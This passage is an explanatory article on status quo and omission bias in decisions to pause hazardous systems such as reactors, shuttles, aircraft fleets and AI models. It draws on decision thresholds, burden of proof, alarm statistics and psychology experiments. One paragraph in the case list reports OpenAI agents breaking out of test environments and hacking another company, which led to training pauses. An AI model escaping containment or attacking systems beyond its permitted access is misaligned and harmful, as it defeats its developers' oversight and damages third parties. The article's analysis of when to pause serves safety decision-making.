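# Status quo bias in decisions to pause a system when warning signs are unclear

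## The decision to pause a running system

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is already in place, beyond what the option's merits and the expense and effort of changing would justify. It becomes a safety problem when an organization is running something hazardous, such as a reactor, an aircraft fleet or an AI model, and sees a sign, often an unclear one, that something may be wrong. The organization can pause the system, which means reversibly stopping its operation, training or release while people investigate, or it can keep the system running during the investigation. Organizations often keep going until somebody proves the danger. This may reflect status quo bias, the private interests of the people in charge, or good sense, and it takes some work to tell which.

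### Four possible outcomes

A driver on a motorway sees the red oil-pressure light come on. Low oil pressure can wreck an engine within minutes, but a worn sensor can also turn the light on. The driver has to choose between pulling over and driving on without knowing whether the engine has a fault.

| | System paused | System kept running |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault is real** | *Caught fault*: a mechanic finds the leak and the engine survives | *Missed fault*: the engine may seize at speed |
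| **No fault** | *Needless pause*: the driver loses an hour to a bad sensor | *Sound continuation*: the driver arrives on time with the light still on |

A false alarm is a warning sign with no real fault behind it, so every case in the bottom row of the table is a false alarm. A driver makes a needless pause only by stopping for one.

The driver chooses a column without knowing which row applies. This is diagnostic uncertainty, which means not knowing whether a warning sign reflects a real fault, or how serious the fault is. Engineers may be quite sure that something has damaged a part and still not know whether the damage endangers anyone.

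Pausing and continuing both carry risk. A car on the hard shoulder can be hit by a lorry, and a reactor that shuts down in a cold spell may leave a grid short of power. The stopping threshold is the probability of a real fault above which pausing has the lower expected harm. It falls as a missed fault becomes more harmful relative to a needless pause. A driver can therefore be right to stop for a fault that probably isn't there, and whether the fault turns out to be real does not settle whether the decision was good.

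The two choices also differ in what the driver learns afterwards. A driver who pulls over usually has a mechanic check the car and finds out whether there was a fault. A driver who continues and arrives safely can't tell whether the sensor was bad or the trip was lucky. If there was a fault, the trip was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck. After ten such trips, the driver may stop treating the light as a warning. Safety researchers call this normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of an anomaly as normal because earlier occurrences did no serious harm. Ten safe trips are some evidence that the engine is sound, but how much depends on how likely a real fault was to cause a noticeable problem by now.

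### The current state and doing nothing

Under the standard theory of rational choice, a decision should depend only on the merits of the options, not on which one is already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) offered people the same options with and without one marked as the existing arrangement, and found that the marking affected their choices. They described the status quo option as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision".

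*Revisiting status quo bias*, a later replication of earlier experiments, defines the bias more loosely, as a general preference for sticking with an option chosen earlier. This definition is too loose for judging safety decisions, because sticking with an earlier choice can be sensible when changing course costs money or the choice rested on good reasons. Only a preference stronger than such reasons justify is a bias. A rough test for a running system is whether the same people, given the same warning, would switch it on today if it were off. If they would not, and the cost of stopping and restarting doesn't explain the difference, they are favouring the current state simply because it is the current state.

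Omission bias, which differs from status quo bias, is the tendency to judge harm from inaction as less bad than equal or smaller harm from action. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) grant that people ordinarily have good reasons to judge omissions more gently, because a person who fails to act may not have known of the danger, and harmful acts usually involve more effort and worse motives. The bias appears when people still judge omissions more gently in cases where those reasons are missing. A manager who has heard a warning, discussed it and decided to keep the system running lacks at least the excuse of ignorance.

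Status quo bias is a preference for the current state, while omission bias is a preference for doing nothing. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's description of the status quo combines the two, which usually occur together. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) give a medical example in which many people will not end life-sustaining treatment that they would never have started in an otherwise identical case. Ending the treatment is both an act and a change, and so is pausing most machines that are already running. These machines continue without anyone doing anything, so both biases favour letting them run, and an observer who sees only the decision cannot tell which bias influenced it.

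Omission bias and status quo bias favour different choices when the current state needs upkeep. Some trains, for example, have a dead man's handle, which applies the brakes unless the driver keeps holding it. Omission bias then favours letting the train stop, while status quo bias favours keeping it running. Ritov and Baron, in *Status-quo and omission biases*, wrote scenarios in which change happens unless somebody acts, and people still preferred inaction. They concluded that omission bias explains at least part of what looks like status quo bias. In a later paper, Baron and Ritov also found an attachment to the status quo that was independent of omission bias, so it seems safest to treat both as real.

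In practice, much depends on what counts as doing nothing, and that can change with how a choice is described. "Staying home" and "not going out" can describe the same evening, the first as an act and the second as an omission. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, whose argument Spranca and colleagues summarize, held that the line between acts and omissions is hard to draw and has no moral weight where one can draw it.

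A schedule can make launching a rocket the default. Without one, launching looks like the act and waiting like the omission, because a rocket stays on the pad unless people fuel it and fire it. But once the agency has fixed a date, the crew and contractors have planned around it, and the countdown will run unless somebody calls a hold, an engineer with doubts has to act to stop the launch. An announced release date can likewise make releasing an AI model the default. Whoever writes the schedule therefore decides, probably without meaning to, which option status quo bias and omission bias will favor.

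People running a system may never explicitly choose whether to pause it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that in ordinary life people often have to notice that there is a decision before they can make one, and that the status quo is even more likely to persist if they never notice. A launch has a meeting in which somebody asks for a "go", but a system that is already running may have no such meeting.

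### Who has to prove what, and how strongly

Rules of proof can also favour the current state, even when nobody involved is biased. The DC Courts, the local courts of Washington, D.C., distinguish the burden of proof, which is about which side must establish a point, from the standard of proof, which is about the degree to which that side must establish it. Everyday speech tends to merge the two.

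In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court lowered the standard of proof without shifting the burden of proof. Sales representatives sued a food distributor for overtime pay, and the distributor replied that they belonged to an exempt category of workers. Everyone agreed that the employer had to prove the exemption, but they disagreed about how strong the proof had to be. The lower courts had required "clear and convincing" evidence. The Supreme Court held that the employer need only show that the exemption was more likely than not to apply, a standard lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence.

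The burden of proof matters because it settles cases that the evidence leaves open. In the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann explained that a court must treat a disputed fact as having happened or not: "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If doubt remains, the side with the burden loses. An organization facing an unclear warning is in much the same position, since it must, for example, either launch a shuttle or delay it. If doubt remains, the system keeps running when the people who want a pause carry the burden, and stops when the operators carry it.

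Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of a real fault at 30%.

- The standard is "more likely than not". Engineers who must prove a fault fail, and the system runs. Operators who must prove the system sound succeed, since 70% is more than half, and the system runs anyway.
- The standard is 99%. Engineers who must prove a fault fail, and the system runs. Operators who must prove the system sound also fail, and the system stops.

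Moving the burden of proof from one side to the other has a very large effect when the standard is demanding, but little effect when it is modest, unless the evidence is evenly balanced or absent. Courts do not compute such percentages, though ICLR's *Burden and standard of proof*, a glossary entry from a publisher of English law reports, gives "the 99% test" as an unofficial name for the criminal standard.

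How high the standard of proof should be depends on which mistakes a society would rather make. In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger (1979) wrote that a standard of proof serves "to allocate the risk of error". The case concerned committing a man to a mental hospital against his will, and the Court chose the middle standard, "clear and convincing" evidence. Under the lower standard, preponderance of the evidence, he would have shared the risk of error equally with the state, although he stood to lose far more. But proof beyond reasonable doubt might be impossible because psychiatric diagnosis is rarely certain, and patients in desperate need of care would then go without it. Burger added that doctors and relatives could catch a mistaken commitment later.

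The analogy is limited because a machine has no liberty to protect, but two of Burger's points also apply to pauses. First, when diagnosis is very uncertain, setting a standard of proof that nobody can meet amounts to deciding for the other side. Second, a decision needs less proof if people can easily undo it when it turns out to be wrong, which favours a lower standard for a pause than for a permanent shutdown.

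The legal theorists Prakken and Sartor note that "burden of proof" covers several burdens. Among them are the burden of production, which is roughly the duty to present evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which means that a party loses if the evidence does not convince. The difference can cause problems in an organization, where an engineer may have to persuade the managers that there is a fault when only the managers can order the inspection that would reveal it.

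Outside the law, the burden of proof tends to fall on whoever wants change. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) traces this idea to the nineteenth-century archbishop Richard Whately, who held that there is a presumption in favour of every existing institution. For Whately, this presumption only determines who has to argue, and does not imply that the institution is probably good. A contrary presumption can defeat it. Whately's example was that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show that it is necessary. Someone who wants a pause might similarly argue that nobody should expose others to a hazard without first showing that it is small.

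The logician Alfred Sidgwick objected that rules about the burden of proof work only where some authority, such as a judge, lays them down. Ordinary argument has no such authority. Many engineering meetings also seem to lack one, so the burden can shift from one side to the other without anyone saying so.

### Three explanations for carrying on

Suppose an organization kept a system running through an unclear warning. Why did it?

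Biased judgement means that the people deciding misjudged the options and would have done so even with nothing personal at stake. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe several ways this can happen. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, expect to feel worse about harm that follows a new action than about harm that follows inaction, and interpret new information as supporting what they have already chosen.

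The people deciding may have read the evidence correctly and kept the system running because a pause would have hurt them personally. A needless pause is visible and can be traced to the person who ordered it, whereas a missed fault may surface years later or never. A pause can also hurt their reputation because, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser observe, reversing a decision can suggest that it was a poor one in the first place.

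Keeping the system running may have been a correct judgement, perhaps because the fault was unlikely and a pause would have been expensive or risky. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also accept that it can be reasonable to analyse a choice once and then leave it alone, as long as circumstances do not change significantly. A warning sign may be such a change, so this defence is weaker after a warning.

Bias, incentives and good judgement are hard to tell apart from the outside. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, investigators found that the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency building it, had never halted construction of a dam once begun, even when safety flaws came to light. Samuelson and Zeckhauser, who recount this finding, interpret it as a bias towards continuing because of money already spent. But an agency that depends on building dams also has an interest in finishing them,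 and abandoning a half-built dam is costly. It is hard to attribute every decision to continue to good judgement, unless all the flaws were minor, but the record alone doesn't show whether bias or incentives were responsible.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Changing the default may help against a bias, but it will do little about a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. If continuing was correct, a remedy would only add needless pauses. The explanations can also be true at the same time, and in a large organization they probably often are.

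### The cases

Four of the cases are older accidents and near misses:

- In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after engineers at its booster contractor had advised against flying in the cold, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight.
- In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on re-entry, after managers had declined to obtain images of a wing that foam had struck during launch.
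- After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the US aviation regulator let the type keep flying until days after a second crash, in Ethiopia, the following March.
- In late 2001 the US nuclear regulator considered ordering the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut down for inspection but let it run into February 2002, and workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid to a thin inner liner.

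The other two come from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether released or internal. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came under a restriction in 2026. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) that OpenAI paused some training in August, and Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that it paused again in September after another escape.

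## How likely a fault must be before stopping is right

An organization can work out its stopping threshold from two numbers. Let *c* be the cost of pausing for a day, including lost output and any harm to people who depend on the system. Let *h* be the expected harm from a day of running with a real fault, counting only harm that a pause would avoid. Most faults do not cause an accident every day, so *h* is an average. If a faulty system has a 1% chance each day of an accident that costs $50 billion, *h* is $500 million.

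| Cost per day | System paused | System kept running |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault is real** | *c* | *h* |
| **No fault** | *c* | 0 |

A day's pause costs *c* whether or not there is a fault. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, a day of running costs *p* × *h* on average. Pausing is therefore cheaper when *p* × *h* is greater than *c*, which means when

*p* > *c* / *h*

Suppose pausing for a day costs a company $5 million (*c*), and running for a day with a fault costs it $500 million (*h*). The threshold is 5/500, or 1%. At a 0.5% chance of a fault, a day of running costs $2.5 million on average, which is less than the cost of pausing, so the company should carry on. At 2% it costs $10 million, so the company should pause.

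Whether the system is currently on or off affects this calculation only through the cost of switching. If stopping and restarting cost $20 million and the pause lasted ten days, that would add $2 million a day to *c* and raise the threshold to 1.4%. A company would then be acting sensibly if it kept running when the probability of a fault was 1.2%, but switching costs would not explain a decision to keep running at 5%. The rest of the example leaves switching costs out.

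### The same rule in weather forecasting and medicine

Since the 1950s, weather forecasters have treated protection as worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Each call for help takes an hour from six villagers whose work is worth $10 an hour, so it costs $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs $600. The boy should therefore call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. He would be right to do so even though as many as 90% of his calls might be false alarms.

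In medicine, a treatment threshold is how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Pauker and Kassirer introduced such a threshold in 1975 and extended it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, write the threshold as 1/(*r* + 1). The ratio *r* is how much worse it is to leave a sick patient untreated than to treat them, divided by how much worse it is to treat a healthy patient than to leave them untreated.

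This formula is equivalent to *c*/*h*. A company that fails to pause for a real fault loses *h* but saves the cost of the pause, *c*, so its extra cost is *h* − *c*. A needless pause costs an extra *c*. So *r* is (*h* − *c*)/*c*, and 1/(*r* + 1) simplifies to *c*/*h*. In the example, *r* is 495/5, or 99, and the threshold is again 1%.

Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, considers whether to give blood thinners to a patient who may have a clot in a deep vein. He estimates that 10% of patients with a clot die without treatment and 2% die with it, while the treatment kills 1% of patients who have no clot. Treatment thus lowers the risk of death by eight percentage points for patients with a clot and raises it by one point for those without. It is the better choice when the chance of a clot is above one in nine, or about 11%, so a doctor should treat many patients who probably have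 no clot.

Thresholds can also be very high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start a very toxic treatment such as chemotherapy. A pause resembles the malaria treatment when it would disrupt little and the fault could be deadly, and is more like chemotherapy when it would disrupt a lot and the fault is minor.

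### What an alarm adds

Engineers at the company with the 1% threshold think there is a 0.5% chance of a real fault on an ordinary day, so they let the system run. Then an alarm goes off. This type of alarm catches 80% of real faults, but it also goes off in 10% of sound systems.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the fault is real. Of 10,000 such systems, 50 have a fault, and the alarm goes off in 40 of them. It also goes off in 995 of the 9,950 sound systems. So 40 of the 1,035 alarms, or about 3.9%, come from systems with a real fault.

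The alarm is probably false, by odds of about 25 to 1. The company should still pause, because running for another day now costs about $19 million on average, while pausing for a day costs $5 million.

If customers have no substitute for the system and a pause costs $40 million a day, the threshold for stopping rises to 8%. Continuing is then right, even though the evidence has not changed. Keeping a system running after an alarm does not by itself show that the managers are biased.

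The same calculation is shorter with odds. A probability of 0.5% is the same as odds of 1 to 199. The alarm is eight times as likely to go off in a faulty system as in a sound one (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by eight, to 8 to 199. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong a piece of evidence is. If the alarm had stayed silent, the chance of a fault would have fallen to about 0.1%.

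People's unaided estimates of probability can be very inaccurate. Nixon and colleagues discuss a study in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated the probability of disease, both before and after a test result. People who similarly overestimated the probability of a fault after an alarm would pause the system needlessly, so errors of judgement don't always favour carrying on.

Frequent false alarms can also teach people to ignore warnings. Roulston and Smith model a public that complies less often as the share of false warnings grows. In a simple version of the model, where protection costs very little compared with the loss, it is best to warn at a probability of about 58%, far above the ordinary threshold. This adjustment saves less than 5% of the expected cost when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. It also matters less to a company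 that can stop its own system, because the company doesn't need the public to comply, though staff may start to bypass an alarm that has often stopped work for nothing.

### Waiting for more data

The system has to be either paused or running while people collect more data about a possible fault. At a 3.9% chance of a fault, a manager may well say that the company needs more data before it does anything as drastic as a pause. More data may be worth having, but waiting for it before pausing means leaving the system running.

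Suppose an inspection takes ten days and would find the same things whether the system is paused or running. If *c* is $5 million, pausing during the inspection costs $50 million and running costs about $193 million on average. If *c* is $40 million, pausing costs $400 million and running still costs about $193 million. (This assumes a constant daily cost, though a long pause may cost more per day than a short one.) The company gets the same data either way, so needing more data is a reason to inspect but not, by itself, a reason to pause or to keep running. That choice still depends on how *c* compares with *p* × *h*.

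Another test helps the company decide whether to stay paused only if at least one possible result would change what it does. Suppose the company pauses and runs a test that is as accurate as the alarm but independent of it. If the test is clean, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.9%, just under the 1% threshold, so the system can restart. If the test also indicates a fault, the chance rises to about 24%, enough to justify a pause even at a cost of $40 million a day.

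Pauker and Kassirer extended their model to cover tests that carry risks of their own, and derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and run the test only in between. In Habbema's example, venography, an X-ray examination of the veins, can settle whether there is a clot but kills 0.2% of patients. The thresholds are then 2.5% and 80%. A doctor who is more than 80% sure of a clot should treat without testing, because the test is riskier than treating without it.

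A company running a system needs a threshold for pausing it during an investigation as well as at the end. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* defines a treatment threshold as the probability needed for action once the available diagnostic arguments are exhausted. This suits a doctor who will make one decision about a treatment. But the company decides every day whether to keep the system running, even if only by default, and can reverse its decision when the results come in.

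Pausing often makes a fault easier to investigate, since mechanics can open a machine that has stopped. But some faults show up only in operation, such as a vibration at full speed or a software error that only real users trigger. A company that paused to investigate one of these would pay *c* every day and learn nothing. If one day of normal running would show whether the fault is real, that day would cost about $19 million on average, the same as four days of pause, so running for the day is better than pausing indefinitely.

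Even so, the exception justifies only a test run, not normal operation. If engineers can cut the possible harm to a tenth by running the system away from the public or at low power, the day costs about $2 million instead of $19 million. The test also needs the instruments and staff to detect the fault, because without them it creates risk and yields very little data.

### Alarms that watch a process over time

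The example has a single alarm, but most systems produce a stream of readings in which a fault can begin at any point. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies when to raise an alarm in such a stream. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes the aim as detecting a change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms within a set limit.

An early method, due to Walter Shewhart, raises an alarm when one measurement falls outside fixed limits. It takes no account of earlier measurements, so it can be slow to catch a small change that shows only in a run of slightly odd readings. E. S. Page's method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running score instead:

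1. Start the score at zero.
2. After each reading, add the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. This is positive if the reading is more typical of a faulty system and negative if it is more typical of a sound one.
3. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a chosen level.

Because of the reset, even a year of normal readings does not offset bad readings that come later. Similarly, the driver's ten safe trips with the oil light on are little evidence against a fault that began this morning.

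Albert Shiryaev's version of the problem adds an assumption about how likely the change is to occur in each period. His solution tracks the probability that the change has already happened. Before each reading, this probability rises a little, because the change may have happened since the last one. The reading then moves it up or down by Bayes' rule. The alarm goes off when the probability passes a fixed threshold. Shiryaev proved that no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same chance of a false alarm.

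Fewer false alarms mean a longer delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's rule on readings whose average rises by one standard deviation, a clear but not dramatic change, with a 1% chance of the change in each period:

| Chance that the alarm comes before the change | Average delay, in readings |
|---|---|
| 12% | 6.9 |
| 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 0.056% | 18.6 |
| 0.00056% | 27.6 |

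When false alarms are already rare, making them ten times rarer delays detection by between four and five more readings. If the company takes one reading a day, moving from the 0.56% row to the 0.00056% row avoids about one false alarm in every 180 but delays the detection of real faults by almost 14 days. At $500 million a day, that delay adds nearly $7 billion in expected harm per fault.

Faint changes take much longer to detect. In another example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the average shifts by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is invisible to the eye, and Shiryaev's rule needs around 500 readings to detect it. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) finds that CUSUM is also slow to detect faint changes and quick to detect marked ones. Demanding strong proof therefore does the most harm when the signs are weak and the fault is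 dangerous.

An alarm can be more sensitive if another check can filter out its false alarms. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) considers settings such as intrusion detection in computer networks, where frequent false alarms may occur for a long time before a real attack and a separate mechanism filters them. For a machine, a short pause with an inspection can do this filtering. When people can lift the pause after a clean inspection, a false alarm does less harm, so the alarm should go off sooner. Shiryaev's problem is an exception because the alarm ends the process for good and all the data come from running it, which gives waiting a value of its own.

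### Where the calculation fails

The probabilities are usually the weakest inputs. The 80% and 10% in the example would have to come from records of past faults, and a new type of system has few or none. If the alarm went off in half of all sound systems instead of 10%, the chance of a fault after an alarm would be only 0.8%, and the company should keep running. If the chance of a fault before the alarm were 2% instead of 0.5%, the chance afterwards would be 14%, and the company should pause even if pausing cost $40 million a day. Shiryaev's rule has a similar weakness, because its proof assumes the statistician knows how readings behave before and after the change.

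A range can still be enough for a decision. If the engineers can say only that the chance of a fault is between 2% and 10%, a company with a 1% threshold should pause wherever in that range the true figure lies. If the threshold is 8%, the range doesn't settle whether to pause, and the decision will go against whichever side has the burden of proof.

Catastrophes are harder to account for, because the average harm may depend on events that nobody has seen. Suppose a fault also brings a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of a $50 trillion disaster. That adds $500 million to *h*, doubling it and cutting the threshold to 0.5%. On average, a system with the fault would run for about 270 years before such a disaster happened, so an ordinary safety record could not confirm or rule out the risk. The formula also minimizes average cost over many decisions, but a low average doesn't help much if one decision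 destroys the company or kills a great many people. That is an argument for giving such losses extra weight. But a large enough imagined disaster would justify stopping anything, and a pause can lead to disasters too, so anyone who cites a possible disaster, whether for or against stopping, should have to explain how it could happen.

Warnings may not be independent. A second alarm raises the chance of a fault from 3.9% to 24% only if the two alarms do not tend to make the same mistake. If both read the same broken sensor, the second adds no information, and the chance stays at 3.9%. Clean results need the same care, because ten from a test that cannot detect the fault are no more reassuring than one.

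An analyst can also count the same uncertainty twice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns that the standard threshold does not apply when the definition of a disease already includes the outcomes that treatment is meant to prevent. Engineers could make this mistake by defining a real fault as one that will cause an accident. Their *p* then already allows for the chance that a defect turns out to be harmless. If *h* also allows for it, the company discounts the danger twice and sets its threshold too high.

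People may also disagree about how bad each mistake would be, and a manager's private threshold can differ from the organization's because the manager does not bear the same losses. Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from the probability of a fault, *p*, instead of from the losses, and calculating (1 − *p*)/*p*. At 3.9% this is about 25, so a pause is right if missing a real fault would be at least 25 times as bad as pausing needlessly. Two people who put that ratio at 50 and 200 can still agree to pause.

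The costs can't be reliably inferred from what organizations do. *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, 2021) surveyed nearly 500 firms in and near the Dallas–Fort Worth area about tornado warnings. At a 25% chance of a tornado, 19% of the firms would take costly precautions such as suspending operations, and at a 50% chance 51% would. The researchers estimated what the firms stood to lose by using the threshold formula in reverse. For example, if a firm acts only at 50% and acting costs about $12,900, it must have about $25,900 at stake. This works only if firms already act at the right threshold, because a firm that waits too long out of status quo bias would look the same as a firm with little to lose.

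## Experiments on the preference for inaction and the current state

Experiments can help separate bias from real differences in consequences, because researchers can hold the outcomes and their probabilities fixed and change only which option is already in place or which one requires someone to act. Psychologists have done this since the 1980s, mostly by giving students or online volunteers short written cases, called vignettes.

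### Marking one option as current

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one question, students divided an agency's highway safety budget between safer cars and safer roads, choosing from four splits. Some students saw only the four splits, while others also learned which one the agency was already using. When the question mentioned no current split, 18% of students gave cars 70% of the money. When 70% was the current figure, 52% chose it, and when the agency was using a different split, 16% did.

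Most questions produced smaller gaps. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled them and estimated that if a fraction *n* of people choose an option when nothing is marked as current, then about

- 0.17 + 0.83*n* choose it when it is the current option
- 0.83*n* choose it when something else is.

Two equally popular options would split about 59% to 41% in favour of whichever was already in place. An option that only 9% of people would pick afresh would get about 25% if it were already in place. The bias was weaker when students had a clear preference, which suggests that it matters more when a warning is unclear. But the individual comparisons were noisy, and only 31 of 54 were statistically significant even by a loose standard. When the researchers explained the results, most students accepted that the pattern existed but seemed to doubt that it had affected their own choices.

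Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions online, two of them with 311 Americans and all four with another 316. They measured the effect of presenting an option as the current one using Cohen's *h*, which compares two percentages and by convention is small at 0.2 and medium at 0.5. For the safety budget, the effect was at least 0.44 for every option. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 for a choice among jobs, and from 0.16 to 0.47 for investments. The question about the colour of a new car produced no consistent effect, although the original study had found an effect for every colour.

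Xiao and colleagues suggest several untested reasons for the failure: changing the colour only requires telling the dealer, the result is certain, and most people know which colours they like. A pause is more like the budget question, since it is costly, its results are uncertain and few people have a settled preference. Keeping the current option can be sensible under these same conditions, so part of the measured effect may not be bias. For example, someone offered a new job may assume that moving house will be a nuisance even if the question doesn't mention it.

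### Living with an earlier choice

Managers have usually chosen the current option themselves. To imitate this, Samuelson and Zeckhauser had students choose a fleet for a regional airline to lease in each of two years, one with a good economic forecast and one with a bad one. Changing the fleet between years cost nothing. In the version that gave the strongest result, 79% of students who got the bad forecast after choosing a fleet for a good year leased a large fleet, compared with 62% of those who started with the bad forecast.

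The students' situation resembles that of an organization that gets a warning after a period of good results, but the evidence is fairly weak. Two of the four versions of the task showed no significant effect. In the version with the strongest effect, the students had two extra fleet sizes to choose from in the second year, so the comparison isn't exact.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied the real health plan choices of Harvard employees in the 1980s, when the traditional Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan was losing market share to newer plans. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 23% of recent enrollees chose it, but 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 still had it. Only about 3% of employees switched plans in a typical year. Some of this loyalty was probably reasonable, because the plan let patients choose their doctor, and a patient with a long-standing doctor has more to lose than a newcomer.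 When the insurer introduced a cheaper version that kept the choice of doctor, 466 people moved to it within a year.

### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

In a vignette by Spranca and colleagues, John, a club tennis player, is about to face a star who he knows is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, the star orders that dressing himself and John keeps quiet. In both endings, the star gets a stomach ache and John wins. Of 57 students, 65% rated keeping quiet as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and 68% made the same kind of distinction in a story about a witness who either lies to the police or stays silent. Among the students who made the distinction, the average gap between ratings was 28 points on a 100-point scale.

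Unlike John, managers who keep a system running generally don't want to do harm, so a medical vignette from the same paper is more useful here. An infection has a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A treatment prevents that but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Forty-eight people rated treating and not treating from −100 to 100, both with these risks and with the two risks swapped. Across all the cases, inaction scored 16 points higher than action. But when treatment was the safer choice, only 13% of the comparisons favoured doing nothing. The preference for inaction therefore affected people's ratings but usually didn't change which option they rated higher.

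In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans. Each participant read only one ending per story, so nobody could compare acting with staying silent. Participants still rated harmful acts as more immoral than harmful omissions, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. They also awarded more compensation to victims of harmful acts.

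However, participants in the replication thought that the person who acted had intended the harm more, by 0.28 and 0.58 standard deviations. Spranca and colleagues had put the endings side by side so that readers would see that the intention was the same in both. Someone who reads only one ending may infer a worse intention from an act, which is ordinarily a good reason to judge it more harshly. The replication shows that people do judge acts and omissions differently, but some of the difference may come from this inference and not from bias.

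*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples and again found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, and there was some evidence that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The weaker effect on decisions is directly relevant to pauses, although managers who expect others to judge them will also care about blame.

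### Vaccination

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but sometimes kills. A parent who cares only about the child's survival should vaccinate whenever the vaccine kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. Most participants would vaccinate only if the risk was well below 9 in 10,000. These reluctant participants would accept about 5 in 10,000 on average, and some would accept no risk.

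In a later version, Baron and Ritov gave 41 people a series of vaccine risks and asked how likely they would be to vaccinate.

| Vaccine deaths per 10,000 children (flu deaths: 10) | Participants who would probably not vaccinate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 9 | 51% |
| 13 | 76% |

A fifth of the participants would probably have refused a vaccine that cut the risk of death by 90%, but most would have accepted even one that carried half the risk of the flu.

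Ritov and Baron found that missing information made people more reluctant to vaccinate, even when the overall risk was unchanged. They told some participants that certain children belonged to a risk group for dying from the vaccine, but that no test could identify those children. A risk group for dying from the flu did not increase reluctance. Ritov and Baron think participants were misapplying a habit that is normally wise, which is to find out whether a child is in a risk group before acting, because here nobody could find out.

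If managers reason in the same way, uncertainty about what a pause might disrupt will discourage them from pausing more than uncertainty about how a fault might develop will discourage them from continuing. Nobody seems to have tested this with operators, but it would help explain why people so often give "we need more data" as a reason to keep a system running.

*Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (Asch, Baron and colleagues, 1994) looked for omission bias in parents' actual choices about the whooping cough vaccine. The researchers mailed a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine, and 103 replied. The 43 who had refused or would refuse it were more likely than the others to think vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. They were also more likely to show omission bias on test questions, even after the researchers controlled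 for their stated beliefs about the danger. The sample was small and far from typical, and a survey can't show that the bias came first, since parents who had already refused may have picked up the reasoning afterwards to defend their choice.

*Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (Connolly and Reb, 2003) challenged this whole line of research. Jamison and colleagues summarize the objections raised by Connolly, Reb and others. Vaccination is morally complicated, and many people have fixed beliefs about it. Participants often have to make awkward trade-offs between small probabilities when a simple choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would do. Some of the effects may also depend on showing participants both options together.

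Refusing a vaccine may not be an omission, because a parent whose child is due for a routine injection has to do something to stop it.

A small follow-up by Baron and Ritov gives the critics some support. They told 29 people how many children had died of flu in the past and how many would die in the coming year without vaccination. Only the forecast should have mattered, but 16 people were more willing to vaccinate when the past figure was worse. Several explained that past deaths made them doubt the forecast. People who doubt the numbers in a vignette can therefore look biased when they are not, and engineers often have good reason to doubt a stated probability.

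### Separating inaction from the current state

Ritov and Baron tried several arrangements of their scenarios in which change happens unless somebody acts. Baron and Ritov later summarized what people preferred:

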